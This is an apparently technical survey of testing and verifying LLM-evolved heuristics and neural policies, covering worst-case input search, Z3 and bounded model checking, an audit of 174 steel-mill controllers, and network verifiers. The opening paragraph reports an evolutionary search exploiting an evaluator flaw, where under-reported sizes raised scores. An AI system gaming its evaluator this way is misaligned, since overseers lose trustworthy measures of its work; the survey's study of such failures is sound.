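The under-reporting is different because the code responsible ran in every test, but no test compared the reported size with the real one. Coverage tools can't detect that a property was never checked. The search also made the problem worse, since under-reporting raised the score and the search kept whatever scored well. An evolutionary search tends to find and exploit errors in its evaluator, just as neural policy training tends to exploit errors in a simulator.

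A neural policy that only scores objects could not have had any of these faults, because it has no access to memory or counters. Code restricted in the same way is also protected. When Dwivedula and colleagues let the model write only a small function that chose among eight eviction candidates from a standard rule, they found no execution-safety violations, but almost no improvement either. With least-recently-used eviction as the standard rule, the best evolved version cut misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with first-in, first-out, while the standard rule alone cut them by 0.04% to 7.53%. Their restricted language, covered in a later section, is meant to allow the search a wider range of programs while still preventing these faults.

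### Searching for the worst input

All the tests so far check whether a policy breaks a rule. Operators also want to know how bad its decisions can get, so they measure the performance gap, which is the difference in performance between the policy's decision and the best possible decision on the same input. Random tests estimate the average gap fairly well but the largest gap poorly, so researchers have built tools that search for the inputs with the largest gap.

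Much of this work uses a routing heuristic called demand pinning, which Microsoft has run on its wide-area network. Finding the best routes for all traffic at once is slow, so demand pinning sends every demand up to a certain size along its shortest path and optimises only the larger ones. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the heuristic carries less traffic than the network could. Traffic from site 1 to site 3 can pass through site 2, over links with a capacity of 100, or take a longer detour with a capacity of 50. There are three demands: 50 from site 1 to site 3, 100 from 1 to 2, and 100 from 2 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning puts the small demand on the short route, where it uses half the capacity of both links. The two large demands then get 50 each, so the network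 carries 150 in total. The best solution sends the small demand by the detour and carries all 250.

Their tool, MetaOpt, finds such cases in large networks. The user describes the heuristic H and the optimal method OPT mathematically, and MetaOpt looks for the input I, here a set of traffic demands, that maximises

gap(I) = OPT(I) − H(I)

This is a bi-level problem, because the choice of I depends on the solutions of two inner optimisation problems, one for the best routing and one for the heuristic's routing. Ordinary solvers don't accept problems nested like this. MetaOpt replaces each inner problem with conditions that its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single problem that a commercial solver can attempt. It also turns an "if" in the heuristic into a set of constraints.

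On Cogentco, a network with nearly 200 sites, MetaOpt found traffic for which demand pinning carried less than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's total capacity. Real traffic is sparse and mostly local, so Namyar and colleagues repeated the search with large demands only between nearby sites. The gap was still 33.4%. They also tried random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing, three black-box methods that use only inputs and results. The gaps MetaOpt found were 1.7 to 17 times larger than those found by the next-best method.

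A bad input can also help researchers repair a readable rule. The traffic that MetaOpt found had many small demands between distant sites, which makes sense because a pinned demand uses capacity on every link along its path. Namyar and colleagues therefore changed the rule to pin a demand only if its sites are close together, which made the largest gap 12.5 times smaller. In another case, MetaOpt found 12 items that fit into 4 bins but that a common two-dimensional packing heuristic puts into 8. The pattern in such examples helped the researchers prove that for every optimal bin count above one, some inputs make the heuristic use at least twice that many bins.

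A gap that a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so a small gap may just mean that the search missed a larger one. MetaOpt can also prove an upper bound when its solver finishes. For one-dimensional packing, it proved that the standard heuristic never needs more than 8 bins for items that fit into 6.

The drawback is that an expert has to write the mathematical description. Demand pinning is only two lines of logic, but encoding it takes an expert one to two days, according to the conference slides of Karimi, Kakarla and colleagues (2026), *MetaEase*. That is too slow to repeat for every candidate in an evolutionary search. Their tool, presented in *Heuristic Analysis from Source Code via Symbolic-Guided Optimization* (2026), works directly on the heuristic's code. It uses symbolic execution to get one input for each path through the program and starts a search from each. At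 every step it samples nearby inputs, fits a smooth curve to the heuristic's results, and moves in the direction that widens the gap. If a step would cross onto another path, where the result might jump, the tool picks a nearby input on the current path instead.

Starting the search from the code's paths made a large difference. On demand pinning in a small network called Abilene, the preprint version of *MetaEase* reports a gap of 21.9% with this method and 0.5% with 30 random starting inputs. The tool also analysed a heuristic that the slides label as LLM-generated, which routes the largest fifth of the demands first and then the rest. It found a gap of 30% on Abilene, while MetaOpt found only 0.02% with four times as much time. If a heuristic has only one code path, the method offers no advantage and falls back on random starting points.

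For neural policies, the corresponding tools use gradients, and researchers often call the search *falsification* because it aims to refute a property. *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "gray-box" version that doesn't need an exact model of every component around the network. DOTE, a neural network that routes traffic, is one test case for such tools. After DOTE had reached 99.95% accuracy on its test data for Abilene, the gray-box tool found an input with a gap of 71.8% of Abilene's capacity. *MetaEase* found a gap of 73.1%, and even plain random search found one of 63.0%.

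On Abilene, the same tool found a worst case of 21.9% for demand pinning, 30% for the LLM-written program and 73.1% for the neural network. These results favour the programs, but Abilene is only one small network, and all three figures are lower bounds on the true worst case. Random search broke DOTE easily, which is perhaps more telling than the exact numbers because DOTE's test accuracy had not revealed the problem.

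Newer work casts doubt on how much a tool needs the source code. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to edit an input repeatedly, with the gap as its reward. Occasionally, LENS identifies which parts of the input matter most for the gap, freezes them and keeps editing the others. On demand pinning, LENS matched MetaOpt without any model of the heuristic, and within the same time it found a gap 3.75 times larger than MetaEase did. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint of *MetaEase*, in which that tool came within about 10% of MetaOpt on four of five networks, although different time limits may explain the discrepancy. Either way, black-box search did poorly in the earlier papers partly because the black-box methods used were weak.

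LENS also works on neural policies, including very large ones. Alizadeh and colleagues tried it on LMTE, a traffic router built around a language model, after training the router to more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out traffic. LENS found an input with a gap of 57.5% of total capacity. When they capped each demand and the total demand at the largest values in the training data, the gap was still about 15%. By the 3/N rule, thousands of clean tests on the usual traffic would have been valid evidence about that traffic, but they would have given no warning of these gaps.

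### Feeding bad inputs back into the search

If a tool can find a heuristic's bad inputs, an evolutionary search can include them in its scoring. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) describes Robusta, a system based on this idea. Robusta starts from an existing heuristic and uses MetaOpt to find inputs with large gaps. A companion tool, described in *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024), then extends these to whole regions of bad inputs. It is meant to accept a region only if the gap is larger inside it than outside by a statistically significant amount. For each region, Robusta compares the heuristic's decisions with the optimal ones and prompts a language model to turn the differences into suggestions. A loop in the style of FunSearch then evolves a separate heuristic for that region.

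In a one-step experiment, Karimi and colleagues gave the model bad inputs alone, bad inputs with explanations, or short suggestions distilled from both. The suggestions worked best, and the researchers think this is because long prompts full of raw examples make the model perform worse.

Evolved code can become much more robust when the evaluator contains the right inputs. Robusta was tested as a whole system on demand pinning in a network with 20 sites, using 1,500 bad inputs that the model had not seen. The largest gap of its heuristics was 0.5% of the original heuristic's largest gap, compared with 14% for ordinary FunSearch. The mean gap was 0.01% for Robusta and 2.07% for FunSearch, and the running time stayed about the same.

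All the bad inputs behind these figures came from an analysis of the original heuristic, so the figures need some care. A new heuristic may have weaknesses elsewhere that the 1,500 test inputs would not reveal. Karimi and colleagues reused the old inputs because MetaOpt needs a mathematical model of each new heuristic, and the language models they tried could not write one. Their result on a larger network is also more modest. A heuristic that Robusta had evolved on a smaller network cut the worst gap on the larger one from 46% to 27%.

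On its *Robusta* project page, Microsoft promises heuristics that are "guaranteed to perform well in practice", but it also lists measuring the new heuristics' gap to the optimum as an unsolved problem. The guarantee remains a goal until someone measures that gap. To do so, Microsoft suggests either teaching language models to write the mathematical models that MetaOpt needs or making MetaEase fast enough to analyse each new heuristic's code directly.

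## How is a short program proved safe for every input?

To prove a short program safe for every input, a tool divides the inputs into groups that the code treats alike and uses algebra, rather than examples, to check each group. The rule below is small enough to check this way by hand. It is a simplified controller for hot steel rolling, in which a mill squeezes a heated slab thinner over several passes. The slab must still become r millimetres thinner, the mill can reduce its thickness by at most m millimetres in one pass, and the rule returns the reduction for the next pass.

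```
def cut(r, m):
    if r <= m:
        return r
    elif r < 2*m:
        return r / 2
    else:
        return 0.8 * m
```

When one pass is enough, the rule removes everything. When two passes are enough, it removes half, to avoid leaving a sliver for the last pass. Otherwise it removes 80% of the limit.

The property to prove is a limit on a single decision. For every r ≥ 0 and m > 0, the cut must not exceed r, because nobody can put steel back on a slab that is too thin, or m, because that could damage the mill. The precondition on m is necessary because with r = 0 and m = −1, the last line returns −0.8, which is more than m.

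### Running the code on ranges

Interval analysis runs a program on ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose r lies between 0 and 105 and m between 20 and 50. In the first branch, r is at most m, so the cut lies between 0 and 50. In the second, r lies between 20 and 100, so half of r lies between 10 and 50. The third returns 80% of m, which lies between 16 and 40. This proves, with a few multiplications, that the cut lies between 0 and 50 for every input in the stated ranges.

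The same analysis can't prove that the cut stays below m. It finds that the cut may be as large as 50 and that m may be as small as 20, but it doesn't track that these two things never happen together, so it reports a possible violation, which is a false alarm. *A Few Graph-Based Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* describes this as a tradeoff for speed, since interval analysis stores a range for each variable but no relations between variables. Methods that need more computation store linear inequalities such as r < 2m, and they would prove both limits here.

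For this rule, splitting the ranges doesn't remove the false alarm, however small the pieces are. When r equals m, the cut equals its limit, m, so there is no slack. Even if r and m both lie between 29.9 and 30.1, the largest possible cut is 30.1 and the smallest possible limit is 29.9, so the cut still appears able to exceed the limit.

Interval analysis is a form of abstract interpretation, a family of methods that replace exact values with safe approximations. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) points out that each step of interval analysis can lose some precision and that the losses add up. The computed range may be too wide but never too narrow, so a proof is still valid. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a tutorial for an open-source verifier, gives an example where the lost precision prevents a proof. The verifier's interval-based analysis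 returned "unknown" for a correct program whose proof depends on the sum of two variables. It also returned "unknown" for a faulty version of the program, but because this analysis cannot identify a concrete run that breaks the property.

### Following each path

Symbolic execution keeps the relations between variables that intervals lose. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how such a tool tracks the next statement to run, an expression for each variable, and a formula that collects the conditions met so far. The tool starts with the symbols r and m in place of numbers. At the first "if", it splits the state into two copies, one assuming r ≤ m and the other r > m. It splits the second copy again at the "elif", which gives three paths. Every allowed input follows exactly one of them.

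| Path condition | Cut | Why the cut is at most r | Why the cut is at most m |
|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ m | r | It equals r | The path condition states it |
| m < r < 2m | r/2 | r is positive, so half of it is less | r is below 2m, so half of it is below m |
| r ≥ 2m | 0.8m | 0.8m is below 2m, which is at most r | m is positive, so 80% of it is less |

A person can fill in the last two columns by inspection, but a tool needs an SMT solver, which works by contradiction. Teaching slides from Bar-Ilan University give the rule: a conclusion follows from some assumptions exactly when the assumptions and the opposite of the conclusion cannot all hold. To prove that the cut stays within m on the second path, the tool asks the solver for values that satisfy

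r > m, r < 2m, r/2 > m

Doubling both sides of the last inequality gives r > 2m, which contradicts the second. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the property holds for every input on that path. If the solver had found values, an engineer could have run them as a counterexample.

This is also why symbolic execution finds faults that random tests miss. In the survey's opening example, a small C function takes two 32-bit inputs, and an assertion fails only for rare combinations of them. The solver derives the failing inputs a = 2 and b = 0 from the path condition. Baldoni and colleagues note that the method is sound and complete when the tool explores every path and the solver can settle every formula.

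Large programs have too many paths to check them all, so engineers often use the same machinery to generate better tests, which don't amount to a proof. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input, such as r = 5 and m = 20, and records the condition r ≤ m. It then negates this condition and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. Baldoni and colleagues report that Microsoft's tools of this kind found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing during the development of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed these bugs.

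### One formula for the whole program

The three queries can also go into a single formula. In Z3's Python interface, the whole safety proof takes three lines:

```
r, m = Reals("r m")
cut = If(r <= m, r, If(r < 2*m, r/2, 0.8*m))
solve(r >= 0, m > 0, Or(cut > r, cut > m))
```

The last line asks for an allowed input that breaks either limit, and Z3 prints "no solution".

Bounded model checking extends this to loops. A mill applies the rule again and again:

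```
while r > 0:
    r = r - cut(r, m)
```

A bounded model checker writes out the body of a loop a fixed number of times and turns the result into one formula. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes how CBMC does this for C programs. If the tool finds no violation, that result covers only the iterations it wrote out. In one of the paper's examples, a small program that takes and releases a lock, CBMC finds no violation with one iteration but finds one with two.

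CBMC can also check whether the chosen number of rounds is enough, by adding the claim that no input needs another round. With r up to 105 and m at least 20, the steel rule needs at most seven passes in exact arithmetic. Jobs with a large r and the smallest m take the most passes. In one such job, the remaining steel goes from 105 to 89, 73, 57, 41, 25, 12.5 and 0. With six rounds, the added claim fails and CBMC would return an example like this one. The claim holds with seven rounds, which proves that every job in these ranges finishes, at least on an ideal mill that makes each cut exactly.

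Some properties can be proved without unrolling the loop. By induction, r never becomes negative over a run of any length if it starts at 0 or more and no pass removes more than r, which the path-by-path proof has already established. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* recommends k-induction, a more general form of induction, for most uses, and describes symbolic execution and bounded model checking as mostly suited to finding violations.

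A report of success is also meaningful only if someone has stated a property to check. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a short function that computes an integer's absolute value. The tool prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", but the code contains no assertions, so CBMC has checked nothing. When they turn on overflow checking, the same function fails on −2,147,483,648, because its absolute value is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

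Most of these tools were built for C, while language-model searches often write Python. Python determines a variable's type only when the program runs, but a solver needs the types in advance. In *ESBMC-Python*, Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first bounded model checker for Python. It reads type annotations, infers the missing types, and translates the program into formulas. They report that it found a real problem in the specification of Ethereum's consensus rules. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the underlying tool, the Python version rejects or approximates paths where a type remains ambiguous. Short numerical heuristics should have fewer such paths than general Python code, because nearly all their variables are numbers.

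### A safe rule can stand still

A controller that always returns 0 never cuts too much, so it satisfies both safety limits, and it never finishes a slab. Safety therefore needs a progress property beside it. Suppose the mill ignores any cut smaller than 1 mm, as the simulator in the study below does. A reasonable requirement is then that if r and m are both at least 1, the rule removes at least 1. To check it, an engineer changes one line of the script:

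```
solve(r >= 1, m >= 1, cut < 1)
```

This time there are solutions, and one is r = 2, m = 1. Two millimetres is not less than twice the limit, so the rule takes the last branch and returns 0.8, which is below the limit. The mill does not make the cut, so r is still 2 at the next pass, and the rule keeps returning 0.8 forever. The second branch can also fail. With r = 1.5 and m = 1.2, it returns 0.75, which is again below the limit.

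This requirement constrains a single decision. It ensures progress over a whole run only if we also assume that the mill carries out every cut of 1 mm or more. If each pass removes at least 1 mm until less than 1 mm remains, the number of passes is finite.

If no real mill has a limit below 2 mm, an engineer can add that to the precondition, and the proof then succeeds. On the second path r is above 2, so half of it is above 1, and on the third the cut is at least 1.6. Alternatively, the engineer can change the code to return min(r, m, max(1, cut)), which satisfies both the safety limits and the progress requirement. Raising every cut to at least 1 mm without the outer min would break the safety limit when only half a millimetre remains. Rerunning the solver after each attempt takes seconds, which is perhaps the most practical benefit of a rule this short.

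### An audit of 174 evolved controllers

*LLM-Driven Heuristic Synthesis for Industrial Process Control* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi, 2026) applied most of these methods to real evolved programs. A language model wrote Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. Each controller receives ten numbers, including the slab's thickness, temperature and grain size (the size of the steel's crystals, which affects its strength). It returns a thickness reduction of 0 to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm, a waiting time before the next pass, and one of seven rolling speeds. A job ends when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

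In each iteration the model proposed a few strategies, usually three, chose one, and wrote the code. It then received a breakdown of the controller's score on eight scenarios. The main experiment consisted of 52 such searches, with 730 iterations in total. On 81 other scenarios, the best controller scored 60.9 on average, compared with 46.7 for a hand-written one with three simple rules. Siboni and colleagues say they deliberately kept the hand-written controller simple, so a better engineer might close some of the gap. A separate campaign restarted the search 15 times on a fixed schedule and used 160 iterations instead of 730. Its best controller scored 51.6 on the eight search scenarios, compared with 55.5 for the best one from the main experiment.

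All of this took place in one simulated environment, and 49 of the 52 searches used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Siboni and colleagues argue that neural policies are too opaque for this kind of work, but they did not train one. Their results therefore show what an audit can establish about evolved programs, but not that a network would have done worse.

The audit covered 174 controllers, 18 from the search that produced the best one and 156 from the restart campaign. It has five layers:

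- 29 checks of the code's structure, which look for things such as forbidden imports, missing return values and divisions that might divide by zero;
- interval analysis of the three outputs;
- a catalogue of 11 specifications for steel rolling, such as "never cut below the target thickness";
- Z3, which tries to prove the specifications;
- property-based tests on 207 inputs, 200 of them random and seven chosen by hand as edge cases.

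The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24 seconds, so a search could audit every candidate it produces.

The audit reported no errors for any controller, but many warnings. For 55% of the controllers, interval analysis could not confirm that the cut stays within its allowed range, and 45% contain a division without a guard against zero. Many of the range warnings may well be false alarms of the kind described above. For example, the analysis is given a current thickness between 5 and 110 mm and a target between 5 and 15 mm. It computes that the remaining steel lies between −10 and 105 mm, because it does not include the constraint that a slab starts out thicker than its target. Controllers with higher scores had slightly more warnings.

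### What the safety proofs are about

The results from Z3 differ a great deal between properties:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Left to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut is never negative, never exceeds the mill's limit and never goes below the target thickness (three properties) | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller grains never shorten the waiting time | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| Higher rolling force never raises the speed | 45 | 2 | 127 |
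| A thicker slab never gets a smaller cut | 0 | 0 | 174 |

The first row is weak evidence about the 174 programs, although it looks like the strongest result in the study. At each pass the simulator gives the controller a *mask*, a list of 501 entries marking which cuts are allowed. A cut is allowed if it is no larger than the mill's limit, 70% of the current thickness, and the steel that remains above the target. The allowed cuts always form an unbroken run from 0 upwards, so the audit can replace the list with one number, the largest allowed cut. Z3 then proves that every cut up to that number satisfies the three safety properties.

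The proof is correct, and the same proof applies to every controller because it shows that any choice inside the mask is safe, however the controller makes it. It does not show that a controller stays inside the mask. The audit only tests this on its 207 inputs, and the evaluator enforces it when the controller runs. All three proofs would also hold for a neural policy behind the same mask. Similarly, the Borg scheduler's guarantee came from the surrounding system, not from the seven evolved lines.

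The proofs also cover only runs in which the controller returns normally, so they establish partial correctness, and only the tests check execution safety. The audit assumes the mill's limit lies between 20 and 50 mm. When Siboni and colleagues later tried a limit of 60 mm, controllers from one of the restarted searches read past the end of the 501-entry list and crashed. The averages exclude those five episodes.

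### Why most monotonicity properties went to the tests

The other rows of the table are about the programs themselves. To prove a monotonicity property, the audit translates the controller into Z3 twice, with separate input names for each copy. It sets every input except one to the same value in both copies, makes the remaining input larger in the first copy, and uses Z3 to search for values that put the outputs in the wrong order.

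Such a query can show that the worked rule isn't monotonic. With m = 10, an r of 10 gives a cut of 10, while an r of 11 gives a cut of 5.5, so the thicker slab gets the smaller cut. The designer may have wanted this, since the rule splits the remaining steel into two equal passes. Siboni and colleagues rate a violation of the corresponding property as a warning rather than an error, which seems right.

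Many properties of the real controllers never reached Z3 because the audit's translator can't translate array operations or calls to helper functions. It handles arithmetic, comparisons, "if" statements and a few functions such as min, max and round. All 174 controllers choose their cut by searching the mask, which is an array, so the translator left the thickness property to the tests for every one of them. Many controllers compute the waiting time or the speed with plain arithmetic, and Z3 could decide the properties of those outputs in well under a second each. The best controller's outputs depend on helper functions and the mask, so Z3 proved only the three facts about the mask for the program that a company would most want to use.

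This is a limit of the translator more than of the solver. *Introduction to Z3* (Pranger, 2023) lists arrays and functions among the things Z3 can reason about. Z3 could probably settle more of the properties if the translator copied each helper function into the place where the code calls it and expressed the search through the mask as a formula. The best controller also uses an exponential to work out how much to cut, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) describes non-linear arithmetic as still difficult for solvers. In the published excerpt, however, the exponent takes only three fixed values, so a translator could compute the three results beforehand. The formula would then be linear, because it would only multiply the thickness by a constant.

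Asking the language model to write code in a simpler style might achieve the same thing with less work. None of the searches did this, because a controller's score depended only on how well it rolled steel.

### The best controller stalled

Siboni and colleagues also tested the controllers on 42 cases outside the usual range, with changes such as thicker slabs, thinner targets and tighter mills. The best controller had passed every safety check but stalled on five of these cases.

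In these cases, a tiny floating-point error made the code skip its branch for finishing a slab. Computers store most decimal fractions with a small error. In Python, 5.3 − 5 gives 0.2999999999999998, so a test for "at least 0.3" fails. The branch for ordinary passes then ran instead and returned a cut of less than 1 mm. The simulator treats a cut that small as no cut, so the slab never reached its target. The query on the worked rule found the same fault, which a rounding error triggered here.

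The published code excerpt makes it fairly clear why thin slabs are at risk. If the grains are already fine enough, the controller's target is a thickness reduction of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. For any slab thinner than about 10.5 mm, that is less than 1 mm. On the six cases with targets of 2 to 4 mm, the best controller scored −17.2 on average, while the hand-written one scored 33.1. Over all 42 cases, the best controller still scored slightly higher, with 41.8 against 37.2. Running four complementary controllers in the simulator and keeping the best result for each case gave 58.7, so keeping other controllers available is one way to handle an occasional stall.

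A proof over exact real numbers would not have found the rounding error. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* discusses how machine arithmetic differs from exact arithmetic. The difference is harmless for the worked rule's two safety limits, because rounding 0.8m can't push it above m. Rounding matters most where a program compares two nearly equal numbers and acts very differently depending on the result.

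A more basic problem is that none of the 11 specifications in the catalogue requires progress, so the audit could not have flagged the stall. Siboni and colleagues propose adding a requirement that the controller cut at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm cut. They say the audit can check this with the same trick that reduces the mask to one number, but that may be too optimistic. The safety proofs work because every cut in the mask is safe. The mask also allows cuts that are too small to meet the new requirement, such as 0.7 mm, so a proof of progress has to follow the code that picks the cut, which the translator could not do for any of the 174 controllers. It might be easier to remove cuts below 1 mm from the mask whenever a cut of at least 1 mm is possible. Every controller that obeys the mask would then make progress, regardless of its code.

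### A proof of the wrong program

Running the audit on 174 controllers instead of one also exposed five defects in the audit tool. Two caused false alarms on 11 controllers each, because the property tests used masks that differed slightly from the simulator's. Two more made parts of the tool crash, and the fifth produced false proofs.

The error arose when a controller set the cut to 0 and later replaced it with the result of a search through the mask. The translator could not handle the replacement, so it kept the 0. Z3 therefore received a program that always cuts 0 mm and correctly proved that it never makes a smaller cut on a thicker slab. The translator also skipped some "if" statements it could not read, along with any "return" inside them. Because of these errors, the tool had "proved" the thickness property for 63 controllers and "refuted" it for 45. The translator now treats a variable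 as unknown unless it can determine the variable's value on every path that reaches the current line. After the repair, the tool gives no verdict on any of the 174 controllers.

The encoding of the waiting-time property had a different error. It compared a fixed formula with itself and ignored the controller, so Z3 proved the property for all 174 controllers. With a correct encoding, Z3 proves it for 98 of them. An earlier version of the paper reported five Z3 proofs for the best controller, but two of them, one for each of these properties, no longer hold.

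The best controller violates the thickness property, so the proof's conclusion was false as well as unfounded. With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm per pass, the controller cuts 2.0 mm from a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm from a 7.05 mm slab. The thicker slab is just too thick for the finishing branch, so the ordinary branch cuts 9.5% of its thickness, which is 0.67 mm, or 0.7 mm to the nearest step. That cut is below the simulator's threshold, so the false proof hid the same weakness that caused the stalls.

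The property-based tests missed this violation too, although they found violations of the same property in 7% of the controllers. To catch it, a test has to compare two slabs that fall on either side of a narrow margin, and 200 random slabs between 5 and 110 mm thick will rarely include such a pair. An engineer who has read the code could test for it directly with pairs of slabs that differ in thickness by 0.05 mm and are close to their target thickness.

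## How is a neural policy verified, and how large can it be?

Checking every path separately works for a rule with three paths but not for a network with 300 neurons, each of which acts as an "if". Network verifiers therefore first compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the output, and they split the problem into cases only where that range is too wide to settle the property. The best tools can now prove some properties of networks with over a hundred million parameters. Whether they can verify a given policy depends less on its parameter count than on how many inputs it has and how much of the input space the property covers.

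### A network with one neuron

The steel-rolling rule compared the remaining steel, r, with the mill's limit, m. A simpler rule always removes as much as it can, which is the smaller of r and m. One neuron is enough to compute this:

y = r − ReLU(r − m)

With r = 8 and m = 5, the neuron outputs 3 and y is 5. With r = 3 and m = 5, the neuron's sum is −2, so it outputs 0 and y is 3. Suppose r lies between 0 and 10 and m between 0 and 5. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 5, which is a limit on a single decision. It is true because y is the smaller of r and m, and m is at most 5.

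Bound propagation in its simplest form pushes these ranges through the network one step at a time:

- r − m lies between 0 − 5 = −5 and 10 − 0 = 10;
- the neuron's output lies between 0 and 10;
- y lies between 0 − 10 = −10 and 10 − 0 = 10.

The real range of y is 0 to 5, so the computed range is valid but far too wide, and the proof fails. A y of 10 would need r to be 10 while the neuron outputs 0, but the neuron outputs 0 only when r is at most m. The intervals don't capture that connection, just as they didn't for the steel rule.

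Branch and bound deals with this by splitting on the neuron. If the neuron is active, its output is r − m, so y = r − (r − m) = m, which is at most 5. If it is inactive, its output is 0 and y = r. The range of r alone reaches 10, so the verifier must also keep the condition that defines this case, r ≤ m. Then y = r ≤ m ≤ 5, and the property holds in both cases.

The same rule as a program is:

```
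def cut(r, m):
    if r <= m:
        return r
    else:
        return m
```

The split on the neuron is this program's "if", and the two cases are its two paths.

### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex handled networks with 300 neurons by postponing the splits. Katz and colleagues built it on the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, and treated each neuron's input and output as two separate variables.

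On the one-neuron network, with neuron input z and output h, Reluplex would look for values that make y greater than 5. At first, the search enforces the linear equations z = r − m and y = r − h but doesn't require h to equal ReLU(z). It might arrive at r = 10, m = 5, z = 5, h = 0 and y = 10. Correcting h to 5 lowers y to 5, which is no longer a violation, so the search has to adjust another value. Reluplex keeps making such repairs and splits on a neuron only when they keep failing. In this example, a split produces a contradiction in both cases, which proves that no violation exists. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks to prove, for instance, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

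The leading tool today is α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it bounds an output with linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers, which preserves some of the relations that intervals lose. A ReLU's output is never below 0 and never below its input z. It is therefore never below αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Putting this into the one-neuron network gives

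y ≤ r − α(r − m) = (1 − α)r + αm

A linear function is largest at a corner of the input box, here r = 10 and m = 5, so the upper bound on y is 10 − 5α. This bound is 10 when α = 0, as before, but drops to 5 when α = 1, which proves the property without any split. The α in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool tunes with gradients.

A split is sometimes necessary even with good slopes. Suppose the property to prove is that y is never negative. The proof needs an upper bound on the neuron's output, h. The best linear bound is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from (−5, 0) to (10, 10), which gives h ≤ ⅔(z + 5) and allows y to be as low as −3.33. Dividing the input ranges into smaller boxes shrinks this error but never completely removes it in the box that contains r = m = 0. A single split on the neuron proves the property, because y equals m in one case and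 r in the other, and neither can be negative.

The β in the name refers to the conditions that come with each split. In the inactive case of the first property, y = r, and the input box alone allows r to reach 10. Since m − r is not negative in this case, the verifier can add any positive multiple of it:

y = r ≤ r + β(m − r)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is m, and the bound drops from 10 to 5. Earlier tools used such conditions by calling a linear programming solver for each case. Here, each condition adds one more number to adjust in a calculation that is almost entirely multiplication and addition.

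Graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic well. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-problems simultaneously on one. Besides ReLU networks, it accepts any function made of supported operations, including sines, products and other networks, so a user can join a controller to a model of the machine it controls and check the combination.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes a new step in the method, which discards parts of a sub-problem once the bounds rule them out. The team reports that this step cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

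### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run every verifier on the same networks and properties, using rented machines of equal cost. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 contest had 3,618 queries about 553 networks. Ladner and colleagues count eleven teams but list thirteen tools, probably because two universities entered two each.

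α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of these queries come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, so the overall percentage has little to do with policies. The five benchmarks in the next table are closer to the schedulers and controllers that this comparison is about. The results are those of α,β-CROWN, which no other tool beat on any of the five.

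| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 139 (75%) | 47 (25%) | 0 |
| NN4Sys | Database lookups, query-size estimates, video bitrate | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| cersyve | Certify the safety of controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 (50%) | 6 (50%) | 0 |
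| LSNC-ReLU | Keep a small drone stable | 275 | 6 | 68 (85%) | 12 (15%) | 0 |
| TLL | Nothing (randomly generated) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 (62.5%) | 12 (37.5%) | 0 |

All 504 queries have an answer. A refuted property counts as a success for the verifier, since it comes with an input that breaks the property. (Rounding makes some of these inputs debatable, and the organisers tightened their rules on this in 2026.)

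Verification has become faster since Reluplex, most clearly on ACAS Xu. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. One of them, PyRAT, took between 1 and 3 seconds on each of the first 45.

The clean sweep should be discounted somewhat, because the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed two of the five benchmarks, NN4Sys and LSNC-ReLU, and many teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. The NN4Sys networks are also simplified. A real learned index, which predicts where a database keeps a record, uses one network to choose which of several others to run. Verifiers had trouble with that switch, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. The switch is an ordinary "if" in the code around the networks, which a symbolic execution tool would handle without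 difficulty.

The LSNC-ReLU networks are the smallest in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, found any proofs for them. PyRAT, which came third overall, found 8 of the 12 counterexamples but no proofs.

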